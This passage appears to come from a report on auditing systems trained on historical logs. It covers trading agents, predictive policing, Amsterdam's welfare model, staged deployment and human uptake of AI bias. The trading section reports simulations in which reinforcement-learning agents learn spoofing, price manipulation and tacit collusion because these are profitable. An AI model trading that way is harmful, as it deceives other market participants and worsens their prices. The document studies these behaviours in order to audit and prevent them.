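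There is very little public evidence on systems trained on traders' decisions, partly because trading firms rarely publish their logs or models. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) cites a 2012 project that inferred traders' goals from their decisions, but its purpose was to identify trading strategies. The danger that a system will copy spoofing or hidden risk from a firm's traders is inferred from how imitation works. Neither the academic studies nor the UK regulator's published reviews document a deployed system that has done so.

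### Discovering misconduct through profit

Studies offer better evidence that a trading system can learn misconduct because it is profitable, without copying anyone. The agents in these studies learned in simulated markets, not from traders' logs.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues modelled a trader building up holdings of two contracts, who could trade honestly or use spoofing to overcome a shortage of willing sellers. When both kinds of action cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in seven of eight situations. From one starting point, it reached the target in two steps instead of four. Raising the cost of manipulation from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, made honest trading the only best choice. Making spoofing unreliable did not have this effect, as it was still sometimes the best choice when it worked only one time in 10.

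In the model, every spoof is fined. If regulators caught one spoof in 10, the fine would have to be about 10 times as large to have the same average effect. The researchers also gave the agent spoofing as a ready-made action and assumed that it worked, so their result is about when spoofing is profitable, not whether an agent could invent it.

Cartea and colleagues addressed that gap. Their program was a market maker, which earns money by buying at slightly lower prices than it sells at. It could place small or large orders on either side of the book, trade immediately or do nothing. Its reward at each step was

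$$\text{trading gain} - \alpha q^2,$$

where $q$ is the number of units it holds or owes and $\alpha$ sets its aversion to risk. Nobody gave it an action called spoofing. The researchers counted a spoof whenever the best strategy was to place a large order on one side and then, at the next step, an order on the other.

They worked out the best strategy mathematically instead of testing one algorithm, since any successful learner should approach that strategy. They used Nasdaq data to set the market's behaviour for six shares, at decision intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. In every case, some values of $\alpha$ made spoofing part of the best strategy. Spoofing was more common with a greater tolerance for risk and rarer with a narrower gap between buying and selling prices.

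These results initially relied on the assumption that a large order always tilts the order book. For most of the shares, the conclusion held even if the order did so only 50–80% of the time, but for Cisco and Intel, it had to do so 80–96% of the time.

Two such programs can also coordinate. In simulations of trading in Amazon shares, with decisions every half second, two market makers operating separately spoofed about 27 and 15 times in 50 steps. After learning in the same market, they spoofed 21 and 32 times, because each could exploit the other's misleading orders. But when both started with the same large holding, learning together reduced their spoofing.

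An agent can manipulate prices without misleading orders. Suppose a unit costs $100, buying one unit raises the price by $1, and impact grows with the square root of the order's size. A trader who buys four units one at a time pushes the price to $104. If each trade takes place halfway between the old and new prices, the four units cost $408. Selling all four at once lowers the price only to $102 and brings in $412, a profit of $4 that comes entirely from the trader's impact on the price.

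Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a reinforcement learning agent could find strategies of this kind. The agent had to start and finish each 21-step session with no shares, so it could expect to profit only by moving the price. At moderate volatility, it found profitable strategies and outperformed a program that had the correct formula for the market but had to estimate the formula's parameters from a similar amount of data. When prices were very volatile, neither succeeded.

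### Collusion without an agreement

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied whether trading programs would learn to stop competing. In each period of the simulation, two programs that can't communicate with each other know an asset's true value and choose how much to trade. Large trades move the price towards the true value and leave less profit for both. The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation.

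When there was little random trading by others, the programs averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Both programs held back, but if the price moved more than usual, they traded aggressively for about two periods before holding back again. The collusion disappeared when the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs.

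When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded less aggressively for a different reason. A program that lost heavily on a large trade by chance seldom tried one again, so it never corrected its low estimate of that trade's value. After a large trade that did well by chance, it repeated the trade until its estimate came back down. Both programs therefore became too cautious, which happened to raise their joint profits. In both settings, more collusion meant less liquid markets and less accurate prices.

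Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs made none. The distinction matters for legal liability, and Dou and colleagues themselves say that competition enforcers look for communication or shared intent. But the other traders get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called. The result may also be hard to reproduce in practice, because the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, in a market whose rules never changed. Real markets may change too fast for that, although firms can train programs in simulators before using them.

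### The audit

Replaying a log at its recorded prices tests only whether a system's forecasts were useful. To test its orders, the auditor needs a market simulator in which other traders react to them. Since nobody knows exactly how traders would react, the auditor should repeat the test with different assumptions about how much the orders move prices, and with orders much larger than those in the log. If the profit disappears when the orders move prices modestly more, the firm should trade smaller amounts or not at all.

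The auditor can then use the simulator to test for manipulation. The auditor makes the system start and finish with no holdings in a market where prices have no predictable trend. Any consistent profit must come from the system's effect on other traders or from a fault in the simulator. A market-making system can also earn an honest profit from the gap between buying and selling prices, so the auditor should subtract that income first.

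A surveillance test counts how often the system places a large order, trades on the opposite side and then cancels the large order. A counterfactual audit can help explain this pattern. The auditor retrains the system with simulated traders that ignore the order book. If the large orders disappear, the system was probably placing them to influence other traders. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) offers a way to judge real orders, using a network trained on individual orders from cryptocurrency exchanges to predict price movements from the size and position of new orders.

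Surveillance shouldn't depend on proving an intent to cancel orders. Cartea and colleagues found that their program sometimes did better when its spoof order was filled, because it could quickly resell what it had bought. The US Dodd-Frank Act's definition of spoofing, which covers commodity markets, relies on an intent to cancel and could miss such cases. Spoofing can also involve two exchanges, so the auditor should combine the firm's orders from every market.

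To test for collusion, the auditor can run several copies of the system together and compare their profits with a competitive benchmark. The auditor can also introduce a sudden artificial price movement to see whether the copies punish each other. Copies that are only too cautious won't do this, so the auditor needs the profit comparison as well.

Stress tests should include crashes, trading halts and days when buyers vanish, especially if the log contains none of these. For a system that may have learned to sell crash insurance, the auditor should calculate the loss on its whole position in a crash larger than any on record. Such crashes are too rare for the auditor to estimate their probability reliably from the log, so the firm has to decide how large a loss it could survive.

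Pre-trade limits block an order that is too large, too far from the market price or beyond the firm's credit limit. They can't stop spoofing if each order is within the limits. A stop control cancels all open orders and prevents new ones, but the firm still holds the positions the system has already taken, so someone must be ready to reduce them by hand.

### What the rules require

In the US, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain controls that systematically limit their financial exposure, including when customers use that access to trade. These controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be errors. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, which oversees brokers, describes periodic tests of the controls,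 an annual certification by the chief executive and reviews for potentially manipulative trading.

The EU's RTS 6, a set of technical standards for algorithmic trading, requires firms to test that an algorithm behaves as intended, works under stress and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. Firms must release it in a controlled way, apply limits before and after trades, monitor for market abuse and be able to cancel all their open orders immediately. They must also assess their own compliance, and their compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

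The UK kept these standards after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checked 10 trading firms against them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found better self-assessments than its 2018 review had, and adequate pre-trade controls at all 10 firms. But some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Some firms considered misconduct mainly after trades, though testing should also have covered it. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some didn't understand well how the vendor had developed them.

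The review created no new requirements, but it praised firms that kept a detailed inventory of each algorithm's purpose, owner, approved users and markets. For a system trained on traders' decisions, the inventory should also name the desks and dates in the training data, list any closed desks missing from that data, and record whether the firm or a regulator ever investigated those traders.

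## Auditing systems trained on police data

A trading log may omit a firm's failed desks, but a police log omits a large share of all crimes. An incident usually enters the log in one of two ways: someone reports it and an officer records it, or an officer on patrol discovers it. If $C$ is the number of crimes in a district, the number on record is roughly

$$R = C\,(p+q),$$

where $p$ is the share that residents report and police record, and $q$ is the share that only police discover. A district can have a long record because it has a lot of crime, because its residents readily call the police, or because many officers patrol it. A model that learns from $R$ alone can't separate these causes.

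How often victims report crimes to the police varies by offence. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a US survey in which victims reported 63% of robberies, but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Police also reject some complaints. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police usually recorded complaints from middle-class residents but tended to reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed communities there were less willing to complain at all. Drug possession seldom has a victim who would call the police, so records of it depend mostly on where officers look.

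### Oakland's drug records

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied drug crime in Oakland, California, because drug use can be estimated from health surveys instead of police records. They applied a national survey to a synthetic population, simulated residents matching the city's demographics, and estimated that drug use varied little across the city. Yet police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, as in the rest of Oakland.

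The researchers then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, where one shock raises the chance of another. Its predicted crime rate for area $r$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate. Each past incident, at time $t_i$, raises the rate by an amount that depends on $\theta$, and the increase fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The formula has no term for how many officers were there to notice each incident.

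Over 2011, the algorithm would have sent police to areas where Black residents lived at about twice the rate for white residents. The rate for people of other races was 1.5 times that for white residents. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to its data. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger gap in crime between the targeted areas and the rest of the city. This is a feedback loop, because the algorithm's predictions affect the data it uses for later predictions.

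Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home, and that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social events, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. Lum accepts the second point but says any unrepresentative record would cause the same problem. The Markup (2021) notes that the study didn't use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. The 20% figure was also an assumption. The study is therefore good evidence that Oakland's records misrepresented drug use and that the algorithm would reproduce the error, but weaker evidence about software that forecasts burglaries.

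### Two districts with equal crime

A small example shows how much the rule for sending patrols matters. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. The force sends out 100 patrols a week, and one patrol in 10 discovers an incident, wherever it goes.

| Rule | Expected new incidents in week 1 | A's share after 1 week | After 10 weeks | After 100 weeks |
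| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patrols in proportion to the record | 6 in A, 4 in B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Every patrol to the leading district | 10 in A, 0 in B | 64% | 80% | 96% |

The first rule preserves the original error, and every week's figures appear to confirm it. Under the second rule, A's share approaches 100%, even though B has just as much crime.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved what happens in the long run when patrols follow the record in proportion and chance plays a part. Their model is an urn of coloured balls:

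1. Put in a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the only officer to that district, and put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
4. Repeat indefinitely.

Suppose first that the officer is equally likely to discover a crime in either district. If the urn starts with $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, A's long-run share is a random draw from a Beta($n_A$, $n_B$) distribution. The average of this distribution is the starting share, so the expected split in the example stays at 60 to 40. In any single city, though, the share can drift. Starting from 60 and 40 incidents, it will usually settle between 50% and 70%. Starting from six and four, it could easily settle anywhere from 30% to 86%, and there is a one-in-four chance that B ends up with the longer record. In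 both cases, the starting record and luck determine where the share settles, even though crime is equal in the two districts.

Now let the chances of discovering a crime differ, with $\lambda_A$ in A and $\lambda_B$ in B. On a day when the officer adds a ball, the probability that it is red is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}.$$

If $\lambda_B$ is larger, this is always below A's current share of the balls, so A's share tends to fall and eventually approaches zero. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the correct split of patrols would be about 48 to 52, but the model ends up sending every patrol to B.

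The proof doesn't show how long this takes. If both districts start with equal records and those records grow as expected, B would reach 90% only after A's record had grown about 3.5 billion times longer. The runaway is much faster if crime rates differ more, if the software discards old records, or if the force sends every patrol to the leading district. An auditor should therefore simulate the period over which the force plans to use the system, as well as the eventual outcome.

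Crimes that residents report make the loop much weaker, since reports arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reports match true crime and count as much as discoveries, A's share $x$ settles where

$$x=\frac{(1+x)\lambda_A}{(1+x)\lambda_A+(2-x)\lambda_B}.$$

Ensign and colleagues used estimated drug-use rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. At those rates, the first area should receive 57% of patrols. The formula gives it about 60%, whereas a system that learned only from police discoveries would eventually give it 100%.

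### What the Los Angeles trial tested

PredPol told critics that it did not use data on arrests or drug offences. Supporters of such systems also argue that patrols deter crime. If so, reported crime should fall where patrols go, and later forecasts should shift to other areas, which would counteract the feedback loop.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, offer evidence from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, patrol officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, in which to spend their spare time. The boxes came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

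The racial make-up of arrests didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). On days when the algorithm chose the boxes, total arrests were level in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. The algorithm's boxes had roughly twice as many arrests as the others, but also more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

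This is useful evidence that, over a few months, the algorithm didn't make the racial pattern of arrests noticeably worse than the analysts did. The trial couldn't show whether that pattern was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They also had too little data to rule out a rise in stops and searches that didn't lead to arrest. The trial couldn't isolate a slow feedback loop either, because the algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime record could affect both. The Markup adds that PredPol's founders conducted the research. Brantingham and colleagues say there may be reason for pessimism about systems that use arrests, discretionary offences or personal information.

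### Victim reports have gaps of their own

Victim reports depend less on where police patrol, but they still reflect differences in who calls the police. Akpinar and colleagues measured the effect of these differences with simulated crime in Bogotá, based on a survey of about 10,000 residents. The share of victims who had reported a crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts. The researchers trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of simulated reports, then had it choose the 50 square kilometres with the most predicted crime on each of 189 days.

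In Usaquén, which had the highest victimization rate and the lowest reporting rate, the model picked only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, it picked 126.1% of the true number. An area in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A simple moving average produced similar errors, so the errors came mainly from the data.

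An auditor can't assume that poor or minority districts always report less crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where the victim and the offender were both Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings. Unequal reporting can therefore send too many patrols to some disadvantaged areas and too few to others.

### The Baltimore simulation

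*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, the simpler practice it was meant to replace, which sends officers where a map of past incidents is densest. The researchers used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols with PredPol's algorithm, a hot-spot map based on the past month and one based on at least a year. They varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crime or aggravated assault only), and whether the systems learned from residents' reports as well as police discoveries. They ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times.

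The table gives the number of settings in which each kind of inequality grew.

| Inequality | PredPol | One-month map | Long-term map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven patrols across neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average share of patrols | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

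Bias usually grew on the first two measures but not on the third. Where a racial gap narrowed, patrols had started concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were shifting towards the other's. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the gap would have reopened in the opposite direction if the run had been longer. Changes in where residents reported crime could also draw patrols away from an old hot spot and temporarily reduce the bias.

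PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings, and in most settings it had smaller average racial gaps than either map. But its inequalities tended to grow faster, so its advantage might not last. It shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when given data on aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white ones when given data on all crimes. A police force therefore can't apply Oakland's result directly to another city or another type of crime.

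The simulation treated Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes and gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported. It therefore left out the unequal reporting that caused the errors in Bogotá. It also assumed that patrols don't deter crime.

### Records made during unlawful policing

Some entries are wrong because of how officers behaved. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined places that had built or bought predictive systems after documented periods of flawed, racially biased or unlawful policing. DataEthics' *US experience with predictive policing and dirty data treat it with skepticism* summarises two of their cases. In Chicago, the researchers found strong evidence that the system used data from such policing. In New Orleans, they thought this extremely likely but couldn't establish the extent, because the city had kept too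 much about its system from the public.

Chicago's system listed people as well as places. Lum and Isaac describe Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record. In 2013, a police commander visited him to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on a list the police had drawn up from arrest data and locations.

Statistical correction can't repair such records reliably. If officers made 100 arrests in a district and 30 had no lawful basis, an analyst who knew only those totals could reduce the weight of the district's arrests by 30%, but couldn't tell which 30 to remove. Records can also be missing crimes. Akpinar and colleagues note that Richardson and colleagues documented police who discouraged victims from filing complaints in order to lower the figures for serious crime. Semsar and colleagues cite a test by Brantingham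 in which adding 10% more crimes noticeably changed a forecasting model, but deleting crimes did so only when the deletions were extensive. Small omissions may therefore matter less than invented or exaggerated offences, at least for that model.

Auditors should compare the dates of the training data with the periods covered by court rulings, official investigations and misconduct findings. If unlawful practice was widespread and nobody can identify the affected entries, developers should exclude all data from that period. If that leaves too little data, they shouldn't build the system. Richardson and colleagues conclude that the public needs ways to learn about such systems and to reject them.

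### Amsterdam's attempt at repair

A welfare project in Amsterdam tested how well a city that makes a serious effort can correct a biased model. According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, its Smart Check system used 15 pieces of information to decide which benefit applications needed further investigation. The city had trained the system on the results of past investigations, which, like police records, depend on whom officials chose to examine.

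The Rainforest Journalism Fund summarises an investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. When tests showed that the model was biased, the city revised it and then tried it on live applications. Some biases appeared again, including one against women. The pilot showed that the system was neither fair nor effective, and the city abandoned it. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary on the case, says that the original model wrongly singled out migrants and men, and that the bias shifted to Dutch nationals and women after developers changed the weights in the training data.

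This one failed project shows that a correction can succeed on old records and fail on new applicants, though it doesn't prove that repair is impossible. A police force therefore shouldn't accept a vendor's test on historical data as proof that a bias is gone. The city discovered the failure in a limited pilot, before relying on the system for all applications.

### The audit

The auditor starts by comparing police records with a victim survey, but such surveys rarely have enough detail. The US national survey covers about 95,000 households but doesn't publish rates for individual neighbourhoods. If the 10,000 participants in Bogotá's survey were spread evenly across the city's districts, about 95 of those in Usaquén would have been victims, and the district's 13% reporting rate would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. An analyst estimating true crime would then have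 to multiply the number of reported crimes by anything from 5 to 16.

Knowing each district's exact reporting rate wouldn't be enough to correct a model's predictions. When Akpinar and colleagues divided their model's predictions by the true reporting rates, the results had roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong places. Auditors can also check violent crime data against ambulance and hospital records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests comparing areas with similar crime patterns to find unusual records, but warns that a difference between two such areas doesn't measure missing crime.

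The next step is to simulate the loop before anyone uses the system. In *FairSense* (2025), She, Biswas and colleagues simulated a crime-forecasting system under 105 combinations of assumptions. The average score for unfairness between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The amount of crime police discovered outside the predicted hot spots explained 69% of the variation in the results, and unfairness grew less when they discovered more there. Police also tended to discover less crime in total under the fairest settings, so the force has to decide how to trade fairness against crime discovery. Auditors should add deterrence and unequal reporting to the simulation, and run it with the existing patrol plan for comparison.

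To correct for patrol effort, developers can give less weight to crimes discovered in places that officers patrol often. Suppose 90 patrols go to area A and 10 to area B, and one in 10 patrols in each area discovers a crime. The log gains nine incidents from A and one from B. Ensign and colleagues would keep each incident from A with a probability of 10% and each one from B with a probability of 90%, which leaves an average of 0.9 incidents from each area. When they filtered PredPol's data this way in simulated one-year runs, its predictions moved close to the correct split but remained noisy.

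This correction should apply only to incidents that police discovered, so the log has to record how the police learned of each incident. The correction also requires a record of patrol time. In the Los Angeles trial, officers registered on their car computers when they entered and left a box. If no patrol ever visits B, there are no discovered incidents there to reweight, so the force has to send some patrols to randomly chosen places. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate everywhere and warn that their solution might fail if this assumption is wrong.

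A field test should then measure accuracy on crimes that police would hear about whether or not a patrol was nearby. Otherwise, a system can score well because the officers it sends to a place find offences there that would have gone unreported. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a Pittsburgh experiment, used offences whose reporting depends less on police presence. The test should also randomize patrol plans, count stops and searches as well as arrests, and measure whether crime falls.

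Evidence that predictive policing reduces crime is mixed. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime in Pittsburgh fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction. In Los Angeles, at average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% when officers used the algorithm's maps and 3.5% when they used analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, lists the difference as statistically significant, but Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better.

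A police force should be free to decide against deploying the system at any stage. It has good reason to do so if the records come from unlawful policing, if no independent data can reveal gaps in reporting, or if a field trial finds no benefit. Residents should take part in this decision because they are the people harmed by unnecessary stops and by a lack of patrols. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 police staff, 11 community representatives and four academics in the UK judged 13 uses of AI. All four groups that assessed individual risk prediction rated it unacceptable. All three groups that assessed hot-spot mapping would allow it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. The organisers recruited participants mainly through a police programme on racial disparities,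 so the participants' views may not represent those of the public.

### The law in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. It also doesn't generally cover forecasts about places, so software like PredPol's can fall outside it. The Act classes some other police uses as high-risk and sets requirements for impact assessments, transparency and human oversight. Jorgensen and colleagues cite critics who think that police exemptions in the Act are so wide that much of what it seems to limit could continue.

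The UK has no equivalent law on police AI and relies mainly on voluntary guidance, alongside general data-protection and equality law. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached equality law by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A national standard asks public bodies to publish how and why they use algorithms, but it is mandatory only for central government, and Jorgensen and colleagues found just two published records from police forces as of 2025. Anyone auditing a British force's system should therefore secure access to its training data and patrol records in the purchase contract.

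## Putting the system into use and watching it

An audit can test a system's advice, but it can't fully predict how staff will respond to it or how their response will change the next log. An organisation can limit the harm from anything the audit missed by introducing the system in stages and deciding beforehand under what conditions to stop.

### Three stages, each with a stopping rule

In shadow mode, the system runs on live cases, but operators don't see its advice. In limited use, a few teams see the advice but still make the decisions. In wider use, more sites start using the system, a few at a time. The numbers below are examples, and each organisation has to choose its own.

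| Stage | What to check | Stop and investigate if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | Live data, hazardous advice, disagreements with operators | The system gives any hazardous recommendation in 3,000 relevant cases |
| Limited use | Hazardous decisions, overrides, workload | Staff make 30 hazardous decisions in 500, where similar teams would make about 20 |
| Wider use | Accidents, near misses, differences between sites | Four serious accidents happen in a year, where past practice led to an average of one |

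The shadow-mode rule suits a hospital that will tolerate at most one hazardous recommendation per 1,000 cases. By the rule of three, 3,000 cases without a hazardous recommendation would support that limit. Even a system with a true rate of one in 10,000 would fail this test about a quarter of the time. After developers fix a fault, the count should restart at zero, because the earlier cases tested a different system.

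In limited use, a system that made no difference would reach 30 hazardous decisions only about 2% of the time, while one that doubled the hazard would do so more than 90% of the time. The team should also stop a system that takes up attention without improving decisions. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test in which Epic's sepsis model raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. In a large pilot they also describe, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

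If accidents average one a year, four in a year would happen by chance about once in 50 years. Waiting for a fourth accident before acting would be a poor safeguard by itself, so every accident and near miss needs its own investigation. If the organisation introduces the system to sites in random order, it can compare the sites using it with those still waiting for it.

Someone outside the project should have the authority to stop the system, and should agree to written rules for stopping it before each stage begins. Otherwise staff may find a reason to discount each warning, as the shuttle engineers did with the eroded seals. Stopping the system also requires staff who can still do the work without it and, on a trading desk, someone to manage the positions that remain open.

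### Reviewing agreements as well as disagreements

The obvious cases to review are those where the system and the operator disagreed. The reviewer should see only what was known at the time, without being told who made which choice or what happened next. After judging each choice against the outside standard, the reviewer should see the operator's reason. If the operator was right because of something missing from the log, developers need to add that information or leave such decisions to people. If the system was right, the operator's colleagues may be making the same mistake.

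When the system and the operators agree, they may share the same unsafe habit. Suppose they disagree in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the system is wrong in 40 of those. If both are wrong in 5% of the other 900, a review of disagreements alone would miss 45 of the system's 85 errors. A random sample of 20 agreements would have a 64% chance of including at least one shared error, and a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance. The reviewers have to come from outside the unit.

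Once staff see the advice before they decide, the disagreement rate becomes harder to interpret. A fall in overrides could mean that the advice has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. A better measure is the share of hazardous recommendations that staff override.

### How people take on a model's errors

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making a model's mistakes after they stop using it. In their second experiment, 199 online participants looked at images of dark and light cells and decided whether each showed an invented disease. The correct answer depended only on which colour was in the majority. For 100 participants, each of the first 60 images came with a label presented as an AI recommendation. The label was correct for 50 images and wrong for the 10 that had 40% dark and 60% light cells. All participants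 then classified 25 more images without help.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated this design with 243 participants, some of whom first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the error rates for the type of image the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase, with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
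| 2023, AI in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 2026, AI in the first phase, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, AI in the first phase, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The bias also spread to images the AI had never labelled. Participants in the 2023 study classified five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Those who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 for the others.

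Practising without the AI first didn't protect people from its mistakes. In the third 2023 experiment, participants who began without the AI made errors on 7% of the critical images, and on 37% once they had its advice. Those who began with the AI made errors on 37%, and still on 33% after it was removed. Across both groups, about 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

The warning made little difference while the AI was on. Afterwards, the warned group's error rate did not differ significantly from that of the unwarned group or that of people who had never used the AI. More specific information may work better. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical images with the AI on, compared with 29% for those who read nothing about its accuracy.

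These studies are good evidence that the effect exists, but weak evidence about its size in a hospital. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard, points out in Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* that the 2023 study involved no trained medical professionals and no approved diagnostic software. The sessions were also short, about 13 minutes in the last 2026 experiment, so they can't show whether the bias lasts for weeks. Vicente and Matute cite some evidence from practice, a case study in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

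*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to a model and back to people. Fifty participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers answered "sad" 65% of the time. A new group of people answered "sad" for 49.9% of sets before working with the network, 56.3% while working with it and 61.4% in the final block.

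The new group learned the bias even though they answered each set before seeing the network's answer. Asking operators to decide first therefore doesn't stop them from learning a bias, but it lets an auditor measure the change. The bias didn't grow when people took the network's place in the experiment.

The network amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a three-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt, but when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time. A model trained on a log in which operators often disagree about similar cases could therefore turn a slight shared bias into a strong one. People who worked with an accurate model, however, made better judgements.

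Staff may not return to their earlier practice after the organisation switches off a faulty system. The organisation should go through the system's known errors with them, then review a sample of the decisions they make without it over the following months.

### Retraining on advised decisions

Developers usually retrain a system on newer records, but once staff follow its advice, those records contain the system's own choices. If staff follow the advice in a share $f$ of cases, the system recommends a shortcut in a share $m$, and staff left to themselves take it in a share $h$, the shortcut's share of the new log is

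$$f\,m+(1-f)\,h.$$

Suppose 70% of operators take the shortcut, so a system that displays the most common action always recommends it. If staff follow the advice 80% of the time and otherwise choose as before, the shortcut's share rises to $0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.7=94\%$. The safer procedure falls from 300 cases in every 1,000 to 60, which leaves less evidence for comparing the two. A developer who doesn't know about the advice could mistake the new log for independent confirmation that experts prefer the shortcut. Ensign and colleagues proved that patrol records can reinforce themselves in a similar way.

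Each log row should record what the system advised, which version gave the advice, whether the operator saw it before deciding, and what the operator did. An operator who overrides the advice should also choose a reason from a short list, such as missing information or unavailable equipment, with space to explain. Reviewers need to check a sample of these reasons, because busy staff may pick whichever is quickest. An override isn't necessarily the right answer to train on, since the operator may have rejected good advice out of habit.

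Tagging the decisions that staff made with the system's advice lets developers leave them out of the training data, but the remaining cases may be unusual. They might come mostly from nights when the software was down, or from cases too difficult for the system to handle. A more reliable method is to withhold the advice in a small random share of cases. If a control room did this for 5% of 10,000 decisions, it could estimate how often staff take a common shortcut without advice, to within about four percentage points. Estimating the rate of rare accidents would require far more data.

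The experiments suggest that staff who use the system in 95% of cases may carry its errors into the 5% they decide without its advice. Withholding advice from whole teams reduces this problem, as long as those teams haven't used the system before.

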